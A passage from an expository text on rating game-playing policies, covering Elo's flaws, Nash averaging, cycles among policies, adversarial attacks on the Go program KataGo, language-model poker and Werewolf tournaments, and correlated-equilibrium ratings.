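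The extra numbers don't guarantee the right order either. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) give a transitive game for which the transitive component of Bertrand and colleagues' model ranks the players in the wrong order, and show that multidimensional Elo can fail in the same way. They trace the problem to using the same numbers to model both who wins and by how much. They fix it by compressing the payoffs before fitting Elo, so that a 55% win rate counts for almost as much as a 95% one. Ann then comes first because she is the favorite in both of her pairings. They prove that with enough compression, Elo gives the right order for any transitive game without ties, but the proof assumes the true win rates are known. When win rates are measured, compression magnifies errors, because a pairing that is really 51% to 49% counts as a clear win for whichever player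 won more of the measured games.

### Copies of a policy

A single rating also goes wrong when the pool contains several policies that play alike. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a cycle. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three have an Elo rating of 0. Adding an exact copy of C gives B another opponent that it usually beats and A another that it usually loses to, so B's rating rises to 63 and A's falls to −63. Elo now makes B about a two-to-one favorite against A, although A still beats B 90% of the time.

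Averaging has the same fault. With one C, each agent's average log-odds are zero. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to 0.55 and lowers A's to −0.55, although no agent plays any better or worse than before. Copies of a task can distort averages in the same way. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a fourth task nearly identical to the third changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking.

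Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, call a rating method *clone invariant* if adding a copy of a policy leaves every existing rating unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. Election theorists have long studied a similar property called "independence of clones". Clone invariance matters for trained policies because a pool often contains several snapshots from the same training run, which may differ in their parameters but play almost identically. Removing duplicates by hand requires someone to decide which policies are different, which becomes impractical as the pool grows.

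People can also exploit the fault. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 language models on 500 prompts, then added duplicates of prompts on which the top-ranked model did badly. With 250 duplicates, that model had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in rankings based on an equilibrium, even with 500.

### How Nash averaging works

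An ordinary average counts every opponent equally, so two copies of C count twice as much as one. *Nash averaging*, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, removes this effect by taking the opponents' weights from a Nash equilibrium.

The evaluator starts with the table of log-odds and imagines a symmetric, zero-sum game in which two people each pick an agent from the pool. Each person's payoff is the log-odds that their agent beats the other's, and either person may pick at random with probabilities they choose. The evaluator then finds an equilibrium, which here is a set of probabilities that no agent in the pool can beat on average. If there are several, the evaluator uses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probabilities most evenly and is always unique. Each agent's score is its average log-odds against opponents drawn with those probabilities.

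In the example with one copy of C, the equilibrium picks A, B and C a third of the time each, and every agent scores zero. When the pool contains two copies, the people choosing have no new way to play, because picking either copy has the same effect. Any division of C's third between the copies is still an equilibrium, and the most even one gives each copy a sixth. A's score is then

(1/3)·0 + (1/3)·2.2 − (1/6)·2.2 − (1/6)·2.2 = 0

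where 2.2 is the log-odds of a 90% win rate. B and both copies of C also score zero. Adding more copies of C would divide its third into smaller pieces without changing any score.

If the results fit Elo exactly, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the highest-rated agent, or divides it equally if several tie for first. Every other agent's score is its log-odds of beating the best. Adding weak agents doesn't change the equilibrium or the other agents' scores, so an evaluator can include every available agent without screening them, if there is enough computing time to measure them all.

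### The limits of Nash averaging

Every agent in the equilibrium mix gets the same score, which can hide real differences. In the Go cycle, under the 98% assumption, the equilibrium gives the value version a probability of 76%, Zen 16% and the policy version 8%, yet all three score zero. A tie is a reasonable answer to which program is best, since each loses to another, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose one. The probabilities contain more information than the scores, although they shouldn't be read as a ranking, because copies of an agent split its probability between them.

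Adding the other AlphaGo versions makes the cycle irrelevant. The full program is the favorite against every other program in the data, so it gets all the weight, and the other programs' ratings reflect only their results against it. It won 99% of its games against the version without rollouts and 95% against the version without the value network. Scores against such a strong opponent depend on rare upsets. Winning two games out of 100 instead of one raises a program's log-odds from −4.6 to −3.9, and the extra win could easily be luck.

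A small change in the data can also change the equilibrium a lot. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents, X, Y and Z. X beats Y and Y beats Z, each about 82% of the time. If Z beats X 50.5% of the time, the three form a cycle and all score zero. If Z's win rate drops to 49.5%, X beats both of the others and the equilibrium puts all its weight on X. Z's score barely changes, but Y's falls from 0 to −1.51. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within half a percentage point takes about 38,000 games, so most evaluators could not tell the two cases apart.

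The equilibrium is stable in a weaker sense, because the mixture remains hard to beat even when the scores computed from it are wrong. For this symmetric game, Balduzzi and colleagues tighten the 2ε bound on the equilibria of an estimated table to ε, where ε is now the largest error in the log-odds. A smoother kind of equilibrium would change less abruptly, but they note that copies of a policy would then affect the result. An evaluator who uses Nash averaging should recompute it on resampled match results to see how much the scores change.

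Like any result from a meta-game, the scores are only as reliable as the pool of policies used to compute them. Balduzzi and colleagues describe this as "garbage in, garbage out". Adding a policy that exploits one of the leaders can change every score, because it can change the weights of all the other policies.

With Nash averaging, the evaluator also gives up control of the weights. Someone who knows that customers will mostly meet one kind of opponent may prefer an ordinary average weighted toward that opponent. Nash averaging sets the weights as if an adversary picked whatever is hardest to beat. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, with one side picking agents and the other picking games, human players tied for first with the best programs of the time. They concluded that the usual set of games favored the programs. But the equilibrium gives more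 weight to games that are hard for the leading agents, so the tie doesn't mean that humans and programs were equally good at a typical game.

Finally, the guarantees require a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria are equally good. Marris and colleagues report that every earlier clone-invariant method was limited to such games. With more players or other payoffs, different equilibria can give the same policy different scores, and choosing the most even equilibrium no longer prevents copies from changing the ratings. Liu and colleagues tested this in a three-player game in which two players chose language models and one chose prompts. When they selected equilibria by ordinary entropy, duplicate prompts changed the ranking.

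## How common are cycles among real policies?

Cycles matter to an evaluator only if they occur among the policies being compared, so a cycle among beginners matters little to someone choosing between two expert programs. Researchers have looked for cycles at different skill levels, in small board games, human chess, superhuman Go programs and language models that play poker.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

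*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the policies for games people enjoy form a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Height represents how good a policy is, and the width at each height represents how much the policies there beat one another in cycles. The middle is wide because mediocre players have many different styles, each good against some styles and bad against others. Among strong players, skill decides more matches and style fewer. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody.

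Czarnecki and colleagues prove that many games contain enormous cycles. In Go, each player can spend the opening placing stones on one half of the board, in an order that encodes an identity number. Once both players know whom they face, they consult a list of who should lose, and that player resigns. Whoever writes the list can make any of these policies beat any other, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof doesn't show how often cycles occur among serious policies.

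To look for the spinning-top shape, Czarnecki and colleagues built meta-games for eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. Their policies were standard search programs that looked up to nine moves ahead or simulated up to 1,000 games before each move. Some versions tried to lose, to fill in the bottom of the shape. Running each setting with 50 random seeds gave 2,000 policies per game, or about 1,000 after removing duplicates. A ninth meta-game used 900 agents that DeepMind had trained while developing AlphaStar, its StarCraft program.

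The study measured cycles by *Nash clustering*. The evaluator finds an equilibrium of the table, as in Nash averaging, and puts every policy that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster, then removes those policies and repeats the procedure on the rest. If the results are transitive and there are no ties, one policy always beats all the others that remain, so every cluster contains a single policy. In rock-paper-scissors, all three throws form one cluster. In all nine tables, the clusters were largest among policies of medium strength and smaller toward the weakest and strongest. But in Blotto, a game from the theoretical literature in which players divide forces among battlefields, the clusters kept growing as strength increased.

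The sampled policies may not be representative. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10^567 policies that behave differently, and the sample came from a few families of search programs. None of those programs had been trained to exploit a particular opponent, so the tables couldn't show whether an opponent trained against the strongest policies could beat them.

The StarCraft agents had the opposite problem. Each new agent trained to beat its predecessors, so the earliest ones lost to nearly all the others. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the table describes AlphaStar's training and not necessarily StarCraft itself.

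The middle of the spinning top may also be wide only because the sample contains many mediocre policies. Czarnecki and colleagues describe a random game in which each payoff is the difference between two policies' strengths plus a random term. The strengths follow a bell curve, so most policies are mediocre, and the random terms form the most cycles among them. This game also looks like a spinning top, even though its random terms are just as large for strong policies as for mediocre ones.

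### How chance creates cycles

Chance alone can produce apparent cycles. Suppose three players are equally good, each pair plays an odd number of games without draws, and whoever wins more games counts as the better player of the pair. The three pairings have eight equally likely combinations of winners, and two of them are cycles, so there is a 25% chance of finding a cycle that doesn't exist. Ten equally good players form 120 trios, which would produce 30 apparent cycles on average.

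Nash clustering has the same weakness. Czarnecki and colleagues generated a table from Elo ratings, which cannot contain a cycle, and found that the clusters grew considerably when they added random errors to the entries. Such errors don't affect their results for the small board games, because a program with a fixed seed always plays the same way, so two matches, one with each player moving first, settle each pairing exactly. But most evaluators have to estimate win rates from a limited number of games.

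One way to test an apparent three-way cycle is to check its least certain matchup. The cycle is real only if each policy is truly favored over the next, so the evidence for the cycle is no stronger than the evidence for that matchup. Someone who has searched 120 trios for a cycle should demand stronger evidence than someone who predicted one particular cycle in advance.

Another test is to simulate tournaments in which cycles arise only by chance. The evaluator fits a transitive model to the real results, uses it to simulate many tournaments with the same number of games, and counts the cycles in each. If the real tournament has no more cycles than the simulated ones, chance is enough to explain them. The model shouldn't be Elo alone, because results can be transitive without fitting Elo.

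More games also help, since they tend to remove false cycles but not real ones. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found an average of about two cycles per sample of 1,000 games of Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, but none in all 31,472 games.

Counting cycles also ignores their strength, since a cycle with 51% win rates counts as much as one with 99% win rates. Bertrand and colleagues suggest splitting the table of log-odds into components and looking at the largest. They prove that, except in borderline cases, each component is either entirely transitive or entirely cyclic, and at most one is transitive. If the largest component is the transitive one, the game is mainly transitive, even if it contains some weak cycles.

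### Human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the spinning top in chess games between people. They collected over a billion records from two chess websites and, for the larger site, sampled 120,000 games from each month. They treated each narrow band of ratings as a policy and made a table of the average results when players from one band met players from another.

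They then applied Nash clustering and counted the three-way cycles that pass through each band. Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700, in every year and on both sites. Most players are also rated in this range, and many complain of being stuck there. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles may be a cause, because a player at this level has to learn to beat many different styles.

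This is weak evidence of cycles between styles. A rating band mixes players of every style, so averaging over the band hides the differences that would cause such cycles. Neighboring bands are also almost equal in strength, so false cycles are likely. If two bands are 10 points apart, Elo gives the stronger one a 51.4% chance of winning. In a sample of 100 games without draws, the weaker band would come out ahead about 35% of the time.

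The method may also create the expected shape. When the sample contained no games between two bands, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's prediction, and a table of Elo predictions has no cycles. Such gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. The shape could therefore be narrow at both ends even if every cycle in the middle were noise. Sanjaya and colleagues did not check how many cycles their method would find in simulated games that had none. *JiangJun* (2023) reports cycles in real games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using the same two measures.

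### A cycle through a superhuman Go program

The clearest cycle among highly skilled policies comes from a deliberate search for one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained *adversaries*, policies whose only purpose is to beat one particular opponent. Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. An adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's neural network to predict replies when planning ahead.

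Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and trained another adversary.

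The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then captures it. This is called the cyclic attack, after the ring rather than cycles of wins. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits* per move, a measure of how much it searches. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million visits per move, KataGo (without the passing rule) lost 72% of the time.

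Yet the adversary loses to most amateurs. This completes a cycle, because the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. The adversary's 95.7% win rate against KataGo over a thousand games is too high to be due to chance. Under Elo, that win rate would put the adversary about 540 points above KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals and the adversary loses to most amateurs.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the cyclic attack on KataGo also works against five other strong programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Human experts have learned to carry it out without help from a computer.

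### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions based on the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to defend well against the original adversary, but adversaries with further training found ways around the defense. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

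One of these was an arms race in which, over nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. Given enough search, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, so it appeared to improve steadily. The table shows how the versions did against adversaries trained to beat them.

| Version of KataGo | Defense | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
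|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Rule against early passing | 4,096 | 96% |
| May 2023 | Practice on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Over twice as much such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Over twice as much such practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Practice on newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
| End of the arms race | Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |

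The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The rows involve different adversaries, so the higher figure for May 2024 doesn't mean that KataGo's defenses got worse. Every figure is a lower bound, since a better adversary might win more often.

An adversary has to win more than half its games to complete a cycle, and three of the six don't. But even a 27% win rate is far too high for a bad player, because under Elo it would put the adversary only about 170 points below a superhuman program.

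Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary against the winner of the arms race, without access to the versions from earlier rounds. The adversary was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. It was less effective when KataGo searched more. Another adversary found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version, also at 512 visits.

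The programs that the attack had beaten all used convolutional networks, which analyze the board through small local patches. As their remaining defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a program of professional strength using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The cyclic attack beat it too. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions that expose its mistakes. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the results may not hold for current versions.

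### Does the Go result refute the spinning top?

Wang and colleagues present their cycle as evidence against the idea that play becomes more transitive as skill increases. Nash clustering shows why. If a table contains KataGo, a professional and an amateur, and the stronger player always wins, each player forms its own cluster. If we add the adversary, and assume that it beats KataGo 95.7% of the time but always loses to the two humans, the top cluster grows from KataGo alone to KataGo, the adversary and the professional, each with roughly a third of the equilibrium's probability.

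A defender of the hypothesis can reply that KataGo may not be near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to shrink as policies approach optimal play, and a program can be far better than any human and still far from optimal. A perfect Go player would at least tie any opponent over two games, playing each color once, so no adversary could beat it. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that training may produce weak policies that beat strong ones, and they mention exploits that humans had found in a program for the video game Dota 2.

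This reply allows the hypothesis to be true but makes it much less useful. If a program that beats every human can still be in the wide part of the spinning top, an evaluator can't infer from a high rating that a policy is safe from cycles. The Go results therefore show that the hypothesis guarantees nothing about today's strongest programs, though it may still describe the full set of possible policies. The results also don't show that cycles are common among policies that nobody has trained to exploit each other. Finding the adversaries took a deliberate search, and a tournament of ordinary Go programs might never include one.

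### Language models at the poker table

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a tournament of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between ten language models, all available in February 2026. They had not trained any of the models to exploit the others. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. To reduce the effect of luck, they used every sequence of 100 deals twice, with the players' seats and cards swapped. They ranked the models by average winnings per 100 hands, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets).

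GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, ahead of o3 with 29.7 and Grok 4 with 27.1. GPT-5 mini was last by a wide margin, losing 94.9. But the order is quite different if we rank the models by how often they won their matches. GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished eighth, and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash, which finished sixth. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

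These upsets don't by themselves make a cycle. GPT-5 mini lost to the other seven models, so there is a cycle if either Gemini model beat one of those seven. Neither Gemini model beat GPT-5.2, which beat everyone, or o3, which lost only to GPT-5.2. The only ones they could have beaten are Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Grok 4 had three winning records, one of them against GPT-5 mini, which it beat 90% of the time. If the other two were against the Gemini models, all the results could still fit a single order, with Grok 4 seventh, GPT-5 mini eighth and the Gemini models at the bottom. Otherwise, at least one Gemini model beat or tied Grok 4. A Gemini win would complete a cycle, because Grok 4 beat GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 mini beat Gemini. The win rates that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues discuss fit both cases, so they don't establish a cycle.

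Even in a complete set of match results, some apparent wins could be due to chance. If a match is one session of 100 hands, then each pair played 200 matches and the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's 65% against Gemini 3 Pro is well outside that margin of 50%, but its 55% against Gemini 3 Flash is within it.

The size of wins and losses explains the gap between the two rankings more simply than cycles do. A player who wins nine matches by 10 big blinds each and loses the tenth by 200 has won 90% of the matches but lost 110 big blinds overall. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's third place to large margins in favorable pairings. GPT-5 mini alone accounts for 68% of the losing models' combined losses, so the ranking by chips depends heavily on how much each model won from it.

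Counting wins can even produce a cycle when the average scores are equal. For example, suppose die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. All three dice average 5, yet A beats B with probability 5/9, B beats C with the same probability, and so does C against A. Evaluators should therefore look for cycles in the payoff that matters for their purpose. In this tournament, that payoff was chips, because the models were instructed to maximize their expected winnings.

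### Cycles in a judge's verdicts

Many tests of language models have no chips or wins to count, so another language model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues prefer games partly because human and machine judges often apply inconsistent standards and can favor long or flattering answers. A judge whose standards change could create a cycle by preferring answer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its thoroughness.

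A cycle can also appear when the judge is consistent. Suppose it ranks three models, from best to worst, as A, B, C on one prompt; B, C, A on another; and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. This cycle reflects real differences in what the models are good at.

An evaluator can tell these cases apart by looking for cycles within single prompts. Repeating each comparison several times, with the two answers in both orders, reveals verdicts that depend on chance or on which answer comes first. If a cycle remains after these repeats, the judge's standards are inconsistent, and testing on more prompts won't correct them.

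## Why do general-sum and asymmetric payoffs need other methods?

Two-player zero-sum games can contain cycles, but they have properties that make evaluation unusually easy. Methods such as Nash averaging rely on these properties, which no longer hold when agents can gain or lose together or when there are more than two agents.

### What two-player zero-sum games provide

Suppose Alice chooses Up or Down while Bob chooses Left or Right. Bob pays Alice 2 if they choose Up and Left, and 1 if they choose Down and Right. In the other two cases, Alice pays Bob 1. If Alice plays Up 40% of the time, she gains an average of 0.2 a round, whatever Bob does. If Bob plays Left 40% of the time, he loses an average of 0.2 a round, whatever Alice does. Neither can guarantee a better average, so 0.2 is the *value* of the game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that every finite two-player zero-sum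 game has exactly one value.

By the theorem, every equilibrium gives Alice the same payoff, and her strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with Bob's strategy from any other (Roughgarden, 2018, *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*). The second result holds because each strategy guarantees the value of the game whatever the other player does. An evaluator can therefore recommend an equilibrium policy without knowing which equilibrium the opponent will follow.

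Finding an equilibrium is also fast. Let A_ij be Alice's payoff when she plays policy i and Bob plays policy j, and let x_i be the probability that she plays i. Her best guarantee v is the solution to

maximize v, subject to v ≤ Σ_i A_ij · x_i for every j

This is a linear program, solvable in time polynomial in the size of the table. Simple learning rules also work. If both players keep favoring the policies that would have done best against the opponent's past play, their average play can get within ε of an equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of policies, divided by ε². Outside zero-sum games, such rules may never converge to an equilibrium, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 with a general-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors.

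### One game, three evaluations

Bach or Stravinsky, also known as Battle of the Sexes, has no single value. The two people get 3 and 2 if they both go to Bach, 2 and 3 if they both go to Stravinsky, and nothing if they go separately. Going to either concert together is an equilibrium.

In the third equilibrium, both people randomize. If the first chooses Bach with probability p, the second expects 2p from Bach and 3(1 − p) from Stravinsky. The second is willing to randomize only if these are equal, so p = 3/5. By the same reasoning, the second person chooses Bach with probability 2/5. They then meet 48% of the time, and each receives an average payoff of 1.2.

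| Equilibrium | Payoffs to the two people | First person's payoff from Bach | First person's payoff from Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attend Bach | 3 and 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Both attend Stravinsky | 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Both randomize | 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

For the first person, Bach can be better than, worse than or as good as Stravinsky, depending on the equilibrium. The equilibria are also not interchangeable, because both people score 0 if the first follows the Bach equilibrium and the second follows the Stravinsky one.

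Choosing among equilibria is called the *equilibrium selection problem*, and the obvious rules don't solve it here. Maximizing the total payoff doesn't decide between the concerts, because the total is 5 at either one. Requiring equal payoffs leaves only the randomized equilibrium, which gives each person less than their less preferred concert would. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed choosing the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. To find it in a game with two players and two policies each, we take the amount each player would lose by being the only one to switch policies, and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 3 × 2 for Bach and 2 × 3 for Stravinsky, so this rule doesn't decide between them either.

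In the stag hunt, risk dominance picks the equilibrium with the lower payoff. A hunter who deviates alone loses 1 at the stag equilibrium and 2 at the hare equilibrium. Hare is risk-dominant because the product of the two hunters' losses is 4 there, compared with 1 at stag. Garrido-Merchán notes that agents learning independently with some noise tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when another has a higher payoff. An evaluator may therefore need one equilibrium to predict what learners will do and another to determine what they could achieve.

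### Why finding an equilibrium can be hard

Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists, but his proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one. Finding one is like following a path through a building to its end. Every room has at most one door in and one door out, and you start in a room with only a door out. The path can't return to the first room, which has no door in, or to any later room, which would need a second door in. It must therefore end in a room with no door out. But if each room is described by 100 binary choices, the path may pass through 2^100 rooms before it ends.

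*PPAD* is the class of search problems that can be translated into finding such an end. A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for PPAD-complete problems but have not proved it. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, the more familiar label "NP-complete" doesn't fit because it applies to yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

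Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that finding an equilibrium to within a tiny error is PPAD-complete in four-player games. Others extended the proof to three players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) proves the same result for two. Two-player games remain hard even if every payoff is 0 or 1, according to *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011). With three players, an exact equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, and finding one is complete for another class, FIXP, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts.

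Being zero-sum doesn't make a game easier to solve once there are three players. Suppose Bach or Stravinsky had a third player who makes no choices and loses 5 whenever the other two meet. The payoffs would always add up to zero, but the other two would face the same decisions and the game would have the same three equilibria. Roughgarden points out that adding such a player turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as two-player games.

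In a zero-sum game between two teams, one team's gain is the other's loss, as in the easy case, but *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players on each side. The proof covers approximations whose permitted error shrinks as the game grows, and leaves open whether a coarser approximation is easier to find.

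These results concern the worst case as games grow, so they don't rule out solving a meta-game with a few dozen policies. Choosing among equilibria is often the bigger problem. Liu and colleagues compared 128 randomized equilibria of a single game between language models.

### When nobody has to lose

If agents can gain together, counting wins may reward the wrong policies. Tit-for-tat, a policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It can never outscore its opponent in a match. With the usual payoffs, the gap between the two scores changes only when one player defects alone, and then by 5 points. Tit-for-tat defects once for each defection by its opponent, except one in the last round, so it either draws or loses by exactly 5 points.

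A policy that always defects never loses a match, but it can score fewer points overall than tit-for-tat. Suppose a pool has two agents that always defect and two that play tit-for-tat, and each pair plays one match of 200 rounds. The two tit-for-tat agents score 600 each when they meet. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat scores 199 and the defector 204, and the two defectors score 200 each against each other. In total, each tit-for-tat agent has 998 points and no wins, while each defector has 608 points and two wins. An Elo rating fitted to wins and losses would rank the defectors first.

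The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of this game around 1980, and tit-for-tat had the highest average score in both. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the original code of all 63 entries and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so the result of Axelrod's single run depended partly on chance.

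The result also depended on which policies entered. The entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many designed their policies to cooperate with it or resemble it. On average, the entries cooperated in 75% of rounds. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of flipping, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. In a field of 272 policies without such noise, Borufsen's was the only one of Axelrod's original entries to make the top 16. In the small pool above, replacing one tit-for-tat agent with a third defector puts the defectors ahead, by 604 points to 597.

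### Whose payoff counts?

An agent's owner may care only about that agent's payoff, while someone responsible for the whole system may care about the total. These goals can conflict. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, but the total falls from 6 to 5.

Adding payoffs also requires a common unit. If all the robots in a warehouse earn one point per parcel delivered, their total is the number of parcels delivered. But designers often give agents separate reward functions with arbitrary scales. Multiplying the second person's payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky by ten makes the totals 23 for Bach and 32 for Stravinsky. Multiplying the first person's by ten instead reverses the totals. Neither change affects anyone's best response, so nobody could discover the right scale by watching them play. An evaluator who wants to maximize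 the total has to decide how much one agent's point is worth relative to another's.

### Unequal roles

Asymmetry is a separate problem that can arise even in zero-sum games. In the version of Werewolf that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used for *Game Arena*, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. The other six form the village team: a Seer, who learns one player's role each night; a Doctor, who protects one player each night; and four ordinary villagers. Each night the werewolves eliminate a player, and each day the survivors debate and vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the surviving players.

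The researchers had one model, Gemini 3 Pro, play all eight seats to measure how fair the rules were. Under standard rules the village won 73% of 500 games, because the Seer could announce their role immediately and the Doctor could then protect them every night. Rule changes, including a ban on protecting the same player twice in a row, reduced the village's win rate to 57%.

Unequal roles can give equally good models different win rates. Suppose one model is on the village team in 80% of its games and another in 50%. Under the standard rules, the first would win about 64% of its games and the second 50%. Assigning roles at random removes this difference in the long run, but win rates from small samples still reflect luck as well as skill.

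In two-player games, swapping seats directly removes any seat advantage. Each pair of models in *Game Arena* played 20 chess games with each color, just as the poker players swapped seats and cards. Even if White wins 55% of decisive games between equal players, this favors neither model because each plays White equally often.

Roles still require different skills when models swap them, so a model that is excellent as a werewolf and poor as the Seer may have the same overall win rate as one that is average at both. Ordinary averages also weight roles by how often they occur, so the Seer counts for only an eighth of the result, however decisive that role is. Trying every allocation takes many games, because eight models can fill the roles in Werewolf in 840 ways. Sometimes swapping is impossible, as with a policy trained only to play the fugitive in Scotland Yard, or robots with different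 motors.

Swapping seats doesn't solve equilibrium selection either. Suppose two agents play Bach or Stravinsky, swap seats and play again, and we average each agent's scores. Two agents that always attend Bach score 2.5 each, and so do two that always attend Stravinsky, but if one always attends Bach and the other always attends Stravinsky, both score 0. The game is now symmetric, but the agents face the same coordination problem as the robots in the corridor.

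### Ratings from correlated equilibria

One response is to let agents coordinate. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a joint policy from a publicly known distribution σ and privately tells each agent its part. No agent can gain by disobeying, given what it has been told. A traffic light works in much this way. Formally, for every agent i, recommended policy π_i and alternative π_i′,

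Σ σ(π_i, π_−i) · [J_i(π_i′, π_−i) − J_i(π_i, π_−i)] ≤ 0

where J_i is agent i's payoff, π_−i stands for the other agents' policies, and the sum runs over all possible π_−i.

In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, each agent has to decide whether to obey before hearing its recommendation. The condition then only compares obeying throughout with always playing some fixed policy π_i′:

Σ σ(π) · [J_i(π_i′, π_−i) − J_i(π)] ≤ 0

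with the sum now over all joint policies. Every Nash equilibrium meets both conditions, but it must also have the agents randomize independently, which is what makes it hard to compute. Without that requirement, the conditions are linear in σ, and linear programming can find a solution quickly.

In Bach or Stravinsky, the mediator can toss a coin to choose a concert and tell both people to attend it. Someone told to attend Bach knows that the other person will be there, so they would score 0 by going to Stravinsky instead. Each person averages 2.5, compared with 1.2 when they randomize separately.

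Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, use such distributions to rate policies. The *payoff rating* of a policy is the agent's average payoff on the occasions when the mediator recommends that policy:

r_i(π_i) = Σ σ(π_−i | π_i) · J_i(π_i, π_−i)

With the coin toss, the first person's ratings are 3 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky. With a partner who picks a concert at random, the same policies would average 1.5 and 1. The payoff rating therefore measures how good a policy is with a well-coordinated partner, and it can mislead someone whose agent will have no mediator.

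A game usually has many coarse correlated equilibria, so a rating still needs a rule for choosing one. Marris and colleagues recommend making the largest gain from disobeying a recommendation as small as possible, then choosing nearly the most even distribution that achieves this. Evenness also matters because a policy's rating is undefined if the equilibrium never recommends it, which can happen when one policy beats all the others. Allowing a slightly larger gain from disobeying gives every policy some probability, but the calculation may then need very high precision.

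One test of the method treated the clubs in the English Premier League's 2018–19 season as policies. In one version, a third player chose whether to back the home or away side, which made the game general-sum. Leicester and Crystal Palace received top ratings for their away performances despite finishing mid-table. But each pair of clubs meets only twice a season, once at each ground, so a single surprising result can change these ratings a lot.

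### Deviation ratings

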